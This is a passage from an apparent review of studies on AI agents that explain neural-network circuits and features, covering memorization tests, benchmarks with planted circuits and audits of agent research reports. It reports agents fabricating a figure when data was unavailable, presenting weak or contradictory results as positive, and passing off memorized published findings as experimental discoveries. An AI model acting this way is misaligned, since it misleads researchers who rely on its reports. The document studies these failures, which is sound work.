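The 80–95% figure covers only actions that the researchers had picked out as wrong, so it is not the share of all explanations that were false. An action counted as wrong if it moved generation in the opposite direction from the next change in demand even though the program's own planner rated a move the other way as better. The prompt asked why the program chose the action and presented the choice as deliberate, which implies that there was a good reason. Raval and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the models simply did what they were told, but they did not test a neutral question.

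Still, the explanations went beyond the evidence. Their figures were correct, but some explanations attributed the action to caution about costs, even though the data the models received contained no costs.

The researchers list many other limits. All 20 cases come from about eight days of data, with no record of how they were selected, and the researchers settled the exact definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. Even without interference, the explanations averaged only 72% on a combined quality measure. The corruption test used a single size of error and no simple detector for comparison. That error was only about 1.5 times the program's normal error, and the models saw one step at a time, so missing it may have been reasonable. The researchers propose fixes for all three failures but test none of them.

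### What changes when the explainer can experiment

None of these explainers chose its own experiments. Those in the studies by Heap, Korznikov and Raval were one-pass systems, and Méloux and colleagues' probes involved no language model. The agents in FIND and MAIA choose their own inputs, so the scores and failure rates here don't apply directly to them.

An agent could have caught some of these mistakes. For the "hand" feature, it could compare "on the other hand" with "she held out her hand", and if both activated the feature equally, it would have to drop the claim about body parts. It could also look at text that activates the feature weakly or not at all, which one-pass explainers usually don't see. But agents often start from top-activating examples too, as MAIA did, so their first hypothesis can come from the same biased sample.

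Causal interventions help only if they can distinguish between the remaining explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network with two components, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either component is on. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the network's behavior perfectly. An agent that tests only A and names it as the mechanism has overclaimed. To find out that both matter, the agent has to force each component on while the input is off and see the output change.

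Interventions don't remove the need for a random control either. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, autoencoders with nearly random directions did as well as trained ones at editing specific facts in a model's output, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. An agent that saw such an edit succeed could easily conclude that it had found a learned feature, unless it also tried the edit with random directions.

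Running more experiments also creates more chances for a false positive. If an agent runs 14 independent tests on a component that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 51%. An agent that reports only the positive result makes the error that the dead salmon study demonstrated. To test directly whether agents notice when there is nothing to find, researchers could give them meaningless results, such as scrambled versions of real ones.

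## A circuit agent given scrambled results and familiar circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results that their circuit agent received, to test whether its explanations depended on them. They did this because the agent was explaining circuits that human researchers had already described in print, and its language model had memorized at least one of those descriptions.

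### Six published circuits and a forgiving grader

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that newer models have since surpassed. It analyzed one component at a time, starting from 20 example prompts. It had four tools. One listed the tokens in a prompt with their positions, and another showed how much a head attended to each token. The third, the logit lens, converted a component's output directly into next-token probabilities, and the fourth was activation patching. After each batch of results, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses (its instructions said two to five). Once it had explained every component, Claude grouped the components by function without running more experiments.

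| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the person who receives something | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Recall an object's color | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
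| Recall which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The first circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They found 26 heads in seven groups. Haklay and colleagues left out one group, the backup heads, which copy the name only when the usual heads are switched off.

GPT-5 graded the agent by matching each explanation to one of the published group descriptions for that circuit. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the group to which the human researchers had assigned the component. The agent often but not consistently agreed with the researchers. It did about as well as a one-pass baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of results for ten prompts and immediately wrote its explanation.

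It is easy to do fairly well on this test. In the box circuit, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so an agent that gave all 64 heads that group's description would score 63%. In the year circuit, one group contains all the heads and the other all the MLP layers, so GPT-5 could choose correctly just from the type of component. The matching also requires only the gist, so an explanation with the right main idea and four false details can earn the same credit as one with none.

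The tie with the baseline is therefore hard to interpret, because the agent's extra experiments may have added little, or they may have added true details that could not earn credit in the grading. Haklay and colleagues see the agent's ability to test and refine its hypotheses as a key advantage that their evaluation missed. That is reasonable, but the grading also didn't check whether the added details were true.

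### Mixing real results with permuted ones

For the scrambling experiment, the researchers used the indirect-object task, the one about naming the recipient. Each time the agent called a tool, they made a second version of the result by randomly permuting its values. With attention, for example, the weights stayed the same but moved to different tokens. They did the same to the logit lens probabilities and to the probability changes from patching. The agent then received a mixture:

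result = (1 − α) × original + α × permuted

At α = 0 the results are real, and at α = 1 they are fully scrambled. The researchers tested both the agent and the one-pass baseline at α = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with three random seeds. Accuracy barely fell up to α = 0.7, but above that it fell substantially for both systems.

Haklay and colleagues leave open two explanations for the flat part of the curve. Claude may have recalled the answer, or it may have recovered the real pattern despite the noise. They conclude only that memorization can't explain the results across all noise levels.

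Arithmetic suggests that recovery could be enough. Suppose a head puts 0.81 of its attention on the correct name (the recipient) in a 14-token prompt and spreads the rest evenly. At α = 0.7, the correct name keeps about 0.24 from the original result, while a random token gets about 0.57 from the permuted one. From a single prompt, the agent would usually pick the wrong token. But if every prompt has its own permutation, the false peaks fall on different tokens, while the real one is always on the recipient.

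Someone who had never heard of the circuit could add up the attention each position received over ten such prompts and choose the position with the highest total. This method would pick the wrong token less than 1% of the time at α = 0.7, about 22% of the time at 0.8 and about 60% at 0.9. It ignores the other tools and assumes the prompts line up neatly, but it becomes unreliable at about the same α as the agent did. High accuracy at α = 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of memorization.

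The fall above 0.7 is more informative. The instructions gave the agent the layer and number of each head and example prompts, so it could have recited the published circuit even at α = 1. But the fall doesn't prove that the explanations at α = 0 came from the experiments, because an agent might rely on memory when the results agree with it and follow the results when they clearly don't.

A stricter test would give the agent clean evidence for a different answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) did this with AI agents that analyze scientific data, by withdrawing or reversing the evidence for an answer. The agents often kept the original answer. Those built on Claude averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but 41% on accuracy grounded in the evidence. They responded more to reversed evidence when the researchers hid the gene names, which suggests that prior knowledge had been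 overriding the data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) likewise found that agents routinely ignore evidence they have gathered. For a circuit, the equivalent test would hide the head's number or show the agent another head's results under that number.

### No option to report an unclear function

At α = 1, the results contained no usable information about what a head does, so the right response was to abstain. The prompts did not include that option. Their instructions were to continue until the agent had "a clear understanding" of the component, and to finish once it thought its hypothesis was proved. The final hypothesis was free text, so the agent could have written that it had found no clear function, but this would have gone against most of its instructions.

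The later stages left even less room to report that a component's function was unclear. The grouping prompt required Claude, partly in capitals, to assign every component to a group. GPT-5 then had to match each explanation to a published description, none of which listed the function as unclear. An honest report of noise would have earned a point only by luck, and a wrong guess carried no extra penalty.

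The guide to patching results could also lead the agent to make causal claims from noise. If patching a component lowered the probability of the correct token, the agent was supposed to conclude that the component was necessary for the best performance, and if patching raised the probability, that the component had been interfering. Only a change of exactly zero counted as no effect. Scrambled probability changes are rarely exactly zero, so an agent that followed the guide literally would find an effect almost every time.

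Other instructions in the prompt encouraged caution. They told the agent to avoid unsupported assumptions, to try to falsify its hypotheses, and never to generate experimental results itself, which Llama-2 had done in FIND. Haklay and colleagues report only accuracy for the scrambled runs, so it is unknown how the agent weighed its instructions under heavy noise. They do not report whether its wording grew more cautious as the noise rose, whether it noticed that its results conflicted, or whether it ever declined to name a function. Describing heads just as firmly at α = 0.9 as at 0 would be clear overclaiming, whereas more hedging would make the drop in accuracy much less worrying. The transcripts of those runs could show which happened, and checking them would take little work.

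### A memorized circuit presented as a finding

To test for memorization, the researchers gave Claude the name of the indirect-object circuit and one example sentence, and asked what it knew. Claude had no experiments or internet access to draw on. Its printed answer correctly placed all 16 heads from five of the six groups. Its only errors were two extra heads in the group that detects repeated names.

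GPT-5, the grader, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. It credited the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also wrote that head 10.7 suppresses the wrong name, when Wang and colleagues had found that it works against the correct one. GPT-5 left out some heads because it wasn't confident about them, but it stated its mistaken claim about head 10.7 without reservation.

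When Claude analyzed the circuit as an agent, it did not say that it recognized the task. Most of its explanations didn't use the published terms either. One exception was the one-pass system's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern, the original paper's term for heads of this type. The instructions may have discouraged Claude from disclosing that it recognized the task, since they required it to base its conclusions only on experimental results and gave it nowhere to mention prior knowledge.

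A recited explanation is an overclaim even if it is correct, because it presents information from the model's training as an experimental finding. The main harm is that readers may mistake it for independent confirmation. Suppose the role a paper assigns to a circuit component has an 80% chance of being right. If experiments would support that role 90% of the time when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, agreement from an agent that relies on the experiments raises the chance to about 92%. An agent that recites the paper would agree either way, so its agreement leaves the chance at 80%.

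When an agent recites published work, it can also leave out the original reservations. Wang and colleagues gave specific evidence that three of the heads copy names. When they simulated each head attending fully to a name, that name was among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But they also wrote that the circuit failed their hardest tests, and they only speculated about why some heads work against the correct answer. Claude nevertheless described their analysis as comprehensive in its recited answer.

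It isn't clear how much of the agent's output was recited from Claude's prior knowledge. Neither system reproduced the published circuit perfectly despite that knowledge, and the drop in accuracy under heavy noise shows that the experimental results affected the output. But for any single explanation, a reader can't tell whether it came from the experiments or from prior knowledge that the experiments didn't contradict.

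Informed guessing can have a similar effect. When the researchers asked Claude about the box circuit, it said each time that it didn't know of a specific published circuit by that name. It still often gave an outline broadly like the published one, in which the network links objects to boxes, looks up the box in question and retrieves its object. The researchers had asked Claude in that prompt to acknowledge missing details rather than speculate, and Claude presented the outline as how such a circuit would need to work. The agent's instructions didn't include that request. The agent also has only a few well-known types of head to guess from. Khan and colleagues left both indirect-object circuits out of their benchmark because an agent might have memorized the published findings.

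### Head 2.6 and other loose human labels

Published human labels can overclaim too. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M. Head 2.6 is the only head in that circuit labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it looks at the token just before the current one and copies information from it. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the label by running the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

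With 150 examples, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 34% and 50%. That is much higher than chance in a passage with dozens of earlier tokens, so the label has some basis, but "previous-token head" is too broad as a general description. The head might behave more regularly at the position where the circuit uses it, which a test on general text can't show.

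The way researchers assign such labels makes this easy. Tigges and colleagues score previous-token behavior by the average share of a head's attention that goes to the preceding token. This score varies by degree, but a category name treats the behavior as either present or absent. For some other types of head, they required a score of only 10%, and they acknowledged that such thresholds can be arbitrary.

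The label for the largest group of heads in the box circuit is also imprecise. Its 40 heads are supposed to find the correct object and copy it to the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of them. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in more than half of the examples. Patching gave the label more support, because replacing a head's output noticeably raised the probability of the correct object in at most 18% of cases, so the heads seldom suppressed the right answer. The 40 heads may well retrieve the object together, even though the description doesn't fit many of them individually.

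An evaluation that uses these labels as its answer key can penalize accurate explanations. If an agent reports that head 2.6 attends to the previous token less than half the time, GPT-5 may match its explanation to another group and mark it wrong, while an agent that recites "previous-token head" gets credit.

### Swapping heads, and differences between runs

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, replacing one head's weights with the other's should barely change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that control where a head attends and, separately, those that control what it copies. They used the average change in predictions over 40 examples as the distance between the two heads. They then used the silhouette score, a standard clustering measure, to check whether heads were closer to their own group than to the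 nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent's average (± spread) | Agent's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Colors | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 |
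| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 |

On average, the agent's groups were better than random ones and worse than the experts' in all five circuits. The researchers call the check a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, so it leaves out the year circuit. Agreement with the experts' groupings ranged from a fairly strong correlation for GPT-2 small's recipient circuit to almost none for Pythia's. The check's main limit is that it tests only the groups, not the explanations, so an agent could group the right heads together, describe them all wrongly, and still get a high score.

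The table also shows how much the agent's results varied between runs. For each circuit, the researchers ran the component analysis three times and grouped each set of explanations five times, which gave 15 groupings per circuit. The agent's best grouping beat the experts' in three of the five circuits. For acronyms, its best score was 0.30, but its average was slightly below zero. Someone who saw only that best score would greatly overestimate the agent.

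Haklay and colleagues suggest using the swap score to select the more coherent runs. This could help, but the best of 15 scores will look good partly by luck, so the chosen grouping needs to be tested on new examples. Averaging over runs could hide instability in individual heads. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that stable average scores for automated explanations can hide similar instability in individual features.

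Each of the agent's runs ended with a hypothesis it was supposed to consider proved, so someone who read only one run would have no warning that another might end with a different hypothesis. Agreement between runs could be a rough measure of confidence, but a memorized answer would also be the same in every run.

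## Untested and over-specific claims about circuits with known roles

Published circuits are a poor standard for grading an agent's explanations, because some of their labels are imprecise and the agent may have memorized them, as Haklay and colleagues showed. In June 2026, Khan and colleagues avoided both problems with AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers with planted circuits. They also rated the intermediate steps their agent, HyVE, took between its first observation and its final description, so their results show both how often HyVE was wrong and where its claims went beyond its evidence.

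### How the roles are known

Each circuit does something simple, such as sorting a list or computing the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". A circuit has two components on average and ten at most. The 163 components are 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads.

The transformers come from *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). To tie components to variables in the original program, the researchers run the transformer on two inputs during training, copy a component's activation from one run into the other, and make the same swap with its variable in the program. Training penalizes the transformer if its output then differs from the program's, or if swapping a component with no assigned variable changes the output. A component that passes these tests has the same effect on the output as its variable, although it may work differently inside.

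Every component has a reference description and one of five tags. An MLP layer can be an indicator, which detects a property of a token; a mapper, which transforms the value at each position; or a combiner, which merges several signals. An attention head can be an aggregator, which summarizes several positions, or a router, which moves content between positions.

HyVE had to tag and describe each component, then state the task the whole circuit performs. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted. A correct description earned 1 point, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Human graders mostly agreed with these grades.

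| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The tag scores look better than they are. Tagging every MLP layer as a mapper and every attention head as an aggregator, without running anything, would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%, and Qwen does only slightly better.

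Task accuracy is also only weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit. HyVE gets up to five examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, and these alone are often enough to identify the task. In the final step, it is instructed to rely on the examples if they conflict with the mechanisms it has found. This helps explain how Gemini could name 83% of the tasks even though its descriptions scored only 0.59 for quality.

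Description quality is the most informative of the three scores, but it is an average, so a score of 0.59 could mean that 59% of the descriptions were right and the rest wrong, or that 18% were right and all the others partly right.

### Hypotheses, plans and code

Khan and colleagues checked the steps of HyVE's loop separately: whether the hypothesis followed from the observation, whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis, and whether the code ran.

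| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis grounding (0–2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Soundness of the test plan (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

For the grounding score, one of the researchers rated how well each model's observations supported its hypotheses about 17 components. For each of the three proprietary models, 16 hypotheses were fully supported and one was partly supported. For Qwen, 7 were fully supported and 10 were partly supported. Qwen often started from a valid but generic observation and added details that the observation didn't support, such as a role for a particular neuron or a rule about positions.

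These samples are small, so even with 16 of 17 hypotheses fully grounded, the share that go beyond the observations could be as high as 29% at the 95% confidence level. The gap between Qwen and the others is too large to be explained by chance, though it rests on one person's ratings. A grounded hypothesis can also be false, since the rater judged only whether it follows from what the agent observed.

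The test plans were weaker. A plan scored 2 if it directly tested the hypothesis, 1 if it was relevant but incomplete, and 0 if it didn't test the hypothesis. Two people rated the plans for the same 17 components, and the researchers kept the lower rating. The raters often disagreed, with agreement of 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for the final descriptions. Language-model judges who scored all the plans ranked the four models in the same order as the human raters, so the ranking is probably right, but the exact scores deserve little weight.

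### A claim that the experiment could not test

One of the transformers labels each word as spam or not, so "Hi", "offer", "free" becomes "not spam", "spam", "spam". Its first MLP layer checks each word against a list of keywords. HyVE observed that this layer was strongly active at every position and that a few neurons dominated. It then hypothesized that the layer detects position-specific spam patterns by combining features of earlier words, though nothing it had observed suggested that the layer used position or earlier words.

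HyVE planned to replace the layer's output at the spam words, set neuron 31 to its average value, and look for a drop in performance. But performance should drop whether the layer combines earlier words or checks each word alone, because the model needs the layer in both cases, so a drop wouldn't favor either account. A better experiment would keep the word "offer" and change the words before it. If the layer's output at "offer" stayed the same, HyVE would have to abandon the claim that the layer combines earlier words.

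In another case, HyVE's final description of a circuit included a wrong detail. The circuit computes the running share of "x" tokens. An MLP layer marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head averages the marks. After the tokens x, c, a, equal attention to all three gives the correct share, (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/3. HyVE's description got the running share right but added that the head attends preferentially to the "x" tokens. If the head put 80% of its attention on the "x" and 10% on each of the other two tokens, the average would be 0.8 instead of 1/3.

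The description got half credit. A plan that Khan and colleagues print for this head would not have caught the mistake, because it only replaces the head's output with an average and measures the damage. That can show that the head matters, but not where it attends. HyVE could have looked at the attention weights directly, since its tools display them. (The grading has a small weakness here too. Equal attention is how the program works, but Gupta and colleagues' training doesn't force the head's attention weights to match the program's.)

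The prompts make this kind of error likely. Khan and colleagues told HyVE that a good hypothesis specifies what the component computes, which positions or tokens it works on, and what it contributes to later components, which amounts to at least three claims. The test plan has to name "the specific prediction of the hypothesis being tested", but the verdict applies to the whole hypothesis. If an experiment supports one claim, the others can therefore reach the final explanation untested.

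### Crashed code and refuted hypotheses

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only 52% of its code ran without error, and a plan produces no evidence if its code crashes. Models often got array shapes wrong, misused the supplied functions, or miscounted positions because of the extra token that marks the start of a text. Tests seem to have been harder to code than observations, at least for some models. In a version of HyVE without the observation stage, where all the code tested hypotheses, the success rate fell to 61% for Gemini and 46% for Qwen.

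HyVE gets up to five attempts to run its code at each stage, then must reach a conclusion from whatever it has. Its only possible verdicts are "support" and "refute", and it is instructed to prefer "refute" if the result is ambiguous. This is a sensible guard against false confirmation, but it gives a failed experiment the same label as a negative result.

The label affects the next round because the instructions require the agent to address why the old hypothesis failed and to constrain the new one accordingly. If the old hypothesis was true and only the code failed, following these instructions leads the agent away from the right answer. GPT-5.4 had the lowest share of supported hypotheses among the proprietary models, which Khan and colleagues attribute to failed code. They don't report how many refuted hypotheses were correct.

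### The "tentative" label

After three hypotheses fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a "tentative" explanation. That label overstates the support for the hypothesis, because the agent has just marked it as refuted. In some cases the experiment contradicted it, and in others the result was merely unclear or missing.

Even this mild warning seems to disappear before the final description. In the printed prompts, the next step receives the final hypotheses under the heading "Validated hypotheses", and the agent is instructed to base each tag and description on the component's "validated hypothesis". The prompt for the circuit summary then opens by stating that all components "have been validated and classified". The output for each component consists of a tag and a one-sentence description, with no field for the status of the evidence.

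A reader can't distinguish a component whose role passed a causal test from one whose role failed three times unless HyVE's code adds a warning to the hypothesis text. The workflow causes this overclaim, which would occur even if the model had judged every experiment correctly. It affects the weaker models most, since Qwen left many components unresolved and Claude left the fewest. An explicit "unresolved" status would be a simple fix, and Khan and colleagues conclude that failed and incomplete experiments should stay visible to human reviewers.

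### Correct descriptions without a test

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its validation stage, so the first hypothesis went straight into the final description. Task accuracy fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Description quality fell by 6 or 7 points for Gemini and Claude and by 1 for the other two.

GPT-5.4's task accuracy changed by three points, which is too little to mean much. That is two or three tasks out of 84, and in repeated runs on a smaller set its task accuracy had a standard deviation of 4 points. So the model with the best test plans gained little or nothing measurable from testing. The most likely reason is its failing code.

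Validation clearly helped Gemini, and probably Claude. But a correct description reveals little about the work behind it. GPT-5.4's descriptions averaged 0.46 with validation and 0.45 without, so a reader could not tell from the score alone which version had produced them. Khan and colleagues treat the version without validation only as a diagnostic, and argue that even a correct description needs a causal test before it is accepted as a mechanism.

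Their comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, makes the same point more strongly. They gave it the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same context as HyVE for 31 tasks, but no prescribed workflow. Both systems got a task accuracy of 0.767, although HyVE did better on tags and descriptions. The researchers then inspected what Claude Code had done:

- In 15 cases it ran a causal intervention.
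- In 12 cases it relied only on observation.
- In 4 cases it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the model.

In those last four cases, anything Claude Code wrote about a component was a guess based on the task, not a finding about the network. Such a guess can easily be right, because a simple task and a two-component circuit leave few possibilities.

The 12 observational cases are better, but *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) points out that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a researcher can read from its activations. The 15 cases with interventions also have limits. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a successful intervention on one prompt doesn't establish that the same mechanism works on others.

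Whether Claude Code overclaimed depends on how it presented its explanations, which Khan and colleagues don't report. Saying that it had inferred a component's role from the examples would have been honest. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 15 of 31 is wide, from about 30% to 67%.

### An arithmetic circuit with misleading signals

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained language model, uses to add three numbers. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues described the circuit in *All for One* (2025), which was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models that HyVE used, so those models are less likely to have memorized it. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama doesn't need to pass information between tokens in the first 15 layers. Over the next two layers, a few attention heads carry the three numbers to the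 last token, and the rest of the computation happens there. When restricted to this route, Llama still solved 99.5% of the sums that it normally gets right.

HyVE had to explain ten components: five heads that carry numbers, three later MLP layers and two later heads. Khan and colleagues deliberately included some that look important but aren't. They established each role through interventions on 99 sums that the model solves correctly. The logit lens turned out to be a poor guide to what matters:

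| Component | Correct answer among the logit lens's top predictions | Model's accuracy without the component |
|---|---|---|
| Head L28H18 | 46% (top 3) | 100% |
| Head L26H3 | 39% (top 3) | 100% |
| Layer 31 MLP | 57% (top 5) | 99% |
| Layer 29 MLP | 39% (top 5) | 100% |
| Layer 20 MLP | 5% (top 5) | 74% |

The first four components have outputs that point towards the answer, but the model hardly depends on any of them. The layer 20 MLP shows almost no sign of the answer, yet removing it reduces the model's accuracy by a quarter. For comparison, removing the head that carries the first number cuts accuracy to 19%.

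The signal from the layer 31 MLP raises the three original numbers and the sums of pairs of them almost as much as it raises the answer, so it isn't specific to the answer. An agent that checked only the correct answer would see a strong signal and could easily conclude that this layer writes the result.

Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided. Claude got 8 right and 2 partly right. GPT-5.4 got 6 right, 3 partly right and 1 wrong. Gemini got 1 right, 2 partly right and 7 wrong. It often treated attention to certain positions, or a logit lens signal, as proof that a component caused the answer. Only four of the ten components combine a strong logit lens signal with little causal effect, so Gemini must have misdescribed at least three of the others.

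On the scale used for the planted circuits, these results come to 0.90 for Claude, 0.75 for GPT-5.4 and 0.20 for Gemini. Gemini had the highest description quality on the planted circuits themselves, at 0.59. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, and the graders were different. But the reversal suggests that a good score on small planted circuits doesn't guarantee that an agent will handle misleading correlations in a real model.

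Claude handled head L16H1 well, testing its explanation and revising it when its prediction failed. It first hypothesized that the head was a main carrier of the third number and predicted that removing it would lower accuracy, but accuracy didn't change. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing, and removing all three supported this. In the researchers' own tests, removing the other two heads cut accuracy to 41%, and removing L16H1 as well cut it to 12%.

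L16H1 also shows why a component can't be called useless just because removing it alone had no measurable effect. The same caution applies to the researchers' reference roles. They describe L28H18 as redundant "in isolation", which leaves open whether some of the late components could substitute for each other.

The roles may also depend on how the sum is written. Mamidanna and colleagues' restricted model handled plain questions about sums of two numbers, but when the addition problems were told as a story about cookies, it solved only 0.5% of the problems the full model solved. An agent that tested a head only on "A+B+C=" prompts would go well beyond its evidence if it said that the head carries the first number in arithmetic generally.

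### Newer models and contrary results

The models in HyVE date from early 2026 or before, but newer agents still misread their own results. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), ten agents searched 131,072 sparse autoencoder features in the language model Gemma-2-9B for the one that best matched a given concept, by writing test sentences and measuring how strongly features responded. The best agent's features separated the concept from similar texts almost as well as features chosen by experts, scoring 93 compared with 99. When the researchers used the features to steer the model's output towards the concept, the best agent's features scored 31 and the experts' scored 58. The agents could not have checked this themselves because they had no tool for steering.

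Other errors were visible in the agents' own measurements. In one run, Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature that responds to Portuguese. It sensibly wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but submitted a feature that responded more strongly to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature that responds to clinical symptoms. Its candidate responded at 70.25 to a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, which should have ruled the feature out. GLM-5.2 submitted it anyway and dismissed the response as negligible in its report.

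## Research reports that contradict their own experiments

When GLM-5.2 dismissed the response of 70.25, it contradicted a result it had just produced. Agents that run whole research projects do this too, and their longer reports make the contradictions harder to find. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, gave an early account of the problem in *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), which describes what the company learned from several months of working with its in-house agent, Scribe. Scribe writes and runs code in a notebook, a file that keeps code, results and commentary together.

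### Optimism in Goodfire's agents

Scribe did some good work. When Goodfire asked it to look for interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, it picked out one that responds to stretches coding for ribosomal RNA, which human researchers had already described in the Evo 2 paper. But Goodfire found its agents "biased toward optimism" and describes three such habits.

Agents sometimes fabricated data when something blocked their work. In Goodfire's example, an agent can't download the dataset it needs, so it draws the final figure with the trend it expects.

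Agents also presented weak results as positive. Goodfire compares this to p-hacking, which means trying or selecting analyses until something looks significant. One agent emphasized the single input in 100 that gave a positive result. Another described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged items that are truly positive with the share of positive items that were flagged. Whether 0.5 is a good score depends on how common positive items are. If half of all items are positive, flagging items by coin flip scores about 0.5, and flagging everything scores 0.67. If only 1% are positive, coin flips score about 0.02, so 0.5 would be far better than chance.

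The remaining habit was to accept at face value an implausibly good result, such as 100% accuracy, that came from the agent's own error. A perfect score often means that the correct answers have leaked into the inputs.

These errors require different checks. A reader can detect fabricated data by finding code that generates numbers instead of loading them, and exaggeration by comparing the wording with the numbers. A bug mistaken for a breakthrough is harder to catch because the report may describe the output accurately even though the code that produced it is wrong.

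Goodfire points out that software agents can run tests to check whether their work is correct. Research has no equivalent, so an agent has to judge when to accept a null result and when to try another approach. Goodfire also recommends running several agents on the same open question, since the effort is worthwhile if one of them finds something. But agents tend to be optimistic, so if only one run reports success, that run most needs checking.

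This practitioners' report gives no rates, so a reader can't tell how often Scribe fabricated data. The models were also from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire expected many of these behaviors to disappear as models improved, and in the meantime had a second model review the work.

### Thirty projects checked by running their code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) measured how often such problems occur. They built a research agent on Scribe and gave it 20 projects. Ten were replications, in which the prompt stated a goal and a hypothesis from published work, such as the indirect-object circuit. The other ten were open questions without a published answer, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The team then added ten code repositories that human researchers had released with their papers, for a total of 30 outputs.

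For each project, the agent had to submit a plan, its code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a report. For the human projects, Bai and colleagues extracted the plan from the paper. A second agent, MechEvalAgent, running on Claude Code, then graded each project on a checklist of up to 23 pass-or-fail items in three groups.

The nine coherence items compare the parts of a project with each other. They cover, for example, whether the conclusions match the results in the notebook, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the report gives the uncertainty of its main results.

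The eleven reproducibility items cover whether the code runs, whether it computes what it is supposed to, and whether repeating the work gives similar results. The same model repeats the experiments in a fresh session, using the plan and code but not the report, because it could otherwise copy the report's conclusions. Another agent then compares the two sets of results and allows numbers to differ by up to 5%.

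The three generalizability items check whether the finding also holds on a new model or new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task. They are lenient because MechEvalAgent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case, and one success is enough. If a finding held in only 40% of new settings, three independent attempts would still produce at least one success 78% of the time. The small number of projects that failed these items is therefore weak evidence that the projects' claims were general.

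### Conclusions that the results did not support

The clearest contradiction came from the replication of the indirect-object circuit, which completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent selected a set of components and tested how well they did the task without the rest of the model. It measured the logit difference, which is the right name's raw score minus the wrong name's, as a percentage of the full model's. A circuit that accounted for all the behavior would score about 100%, and one with no preference between the names would score 0%.

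The agent's circuit scored −4.2%. If the full model favored the right name by 5 points, this circuit would favor the wrong one by 0.21. The agent nevertheless wrote that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

The agent had carried out all five steps of its plan, so it had the evidence but reported the opposite. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was relying on published work it had memorized. The prompt also specified which hypothesis to test. Human researchers have good evidence for that hypothesis, so it may well be true, but this experiment did not support it. MechEvalAgent caught the contradiction but overstated it slightly by calling the circuit worse than random. The original report included no error bars, so we can't tell whether −4.2% differs from zero.

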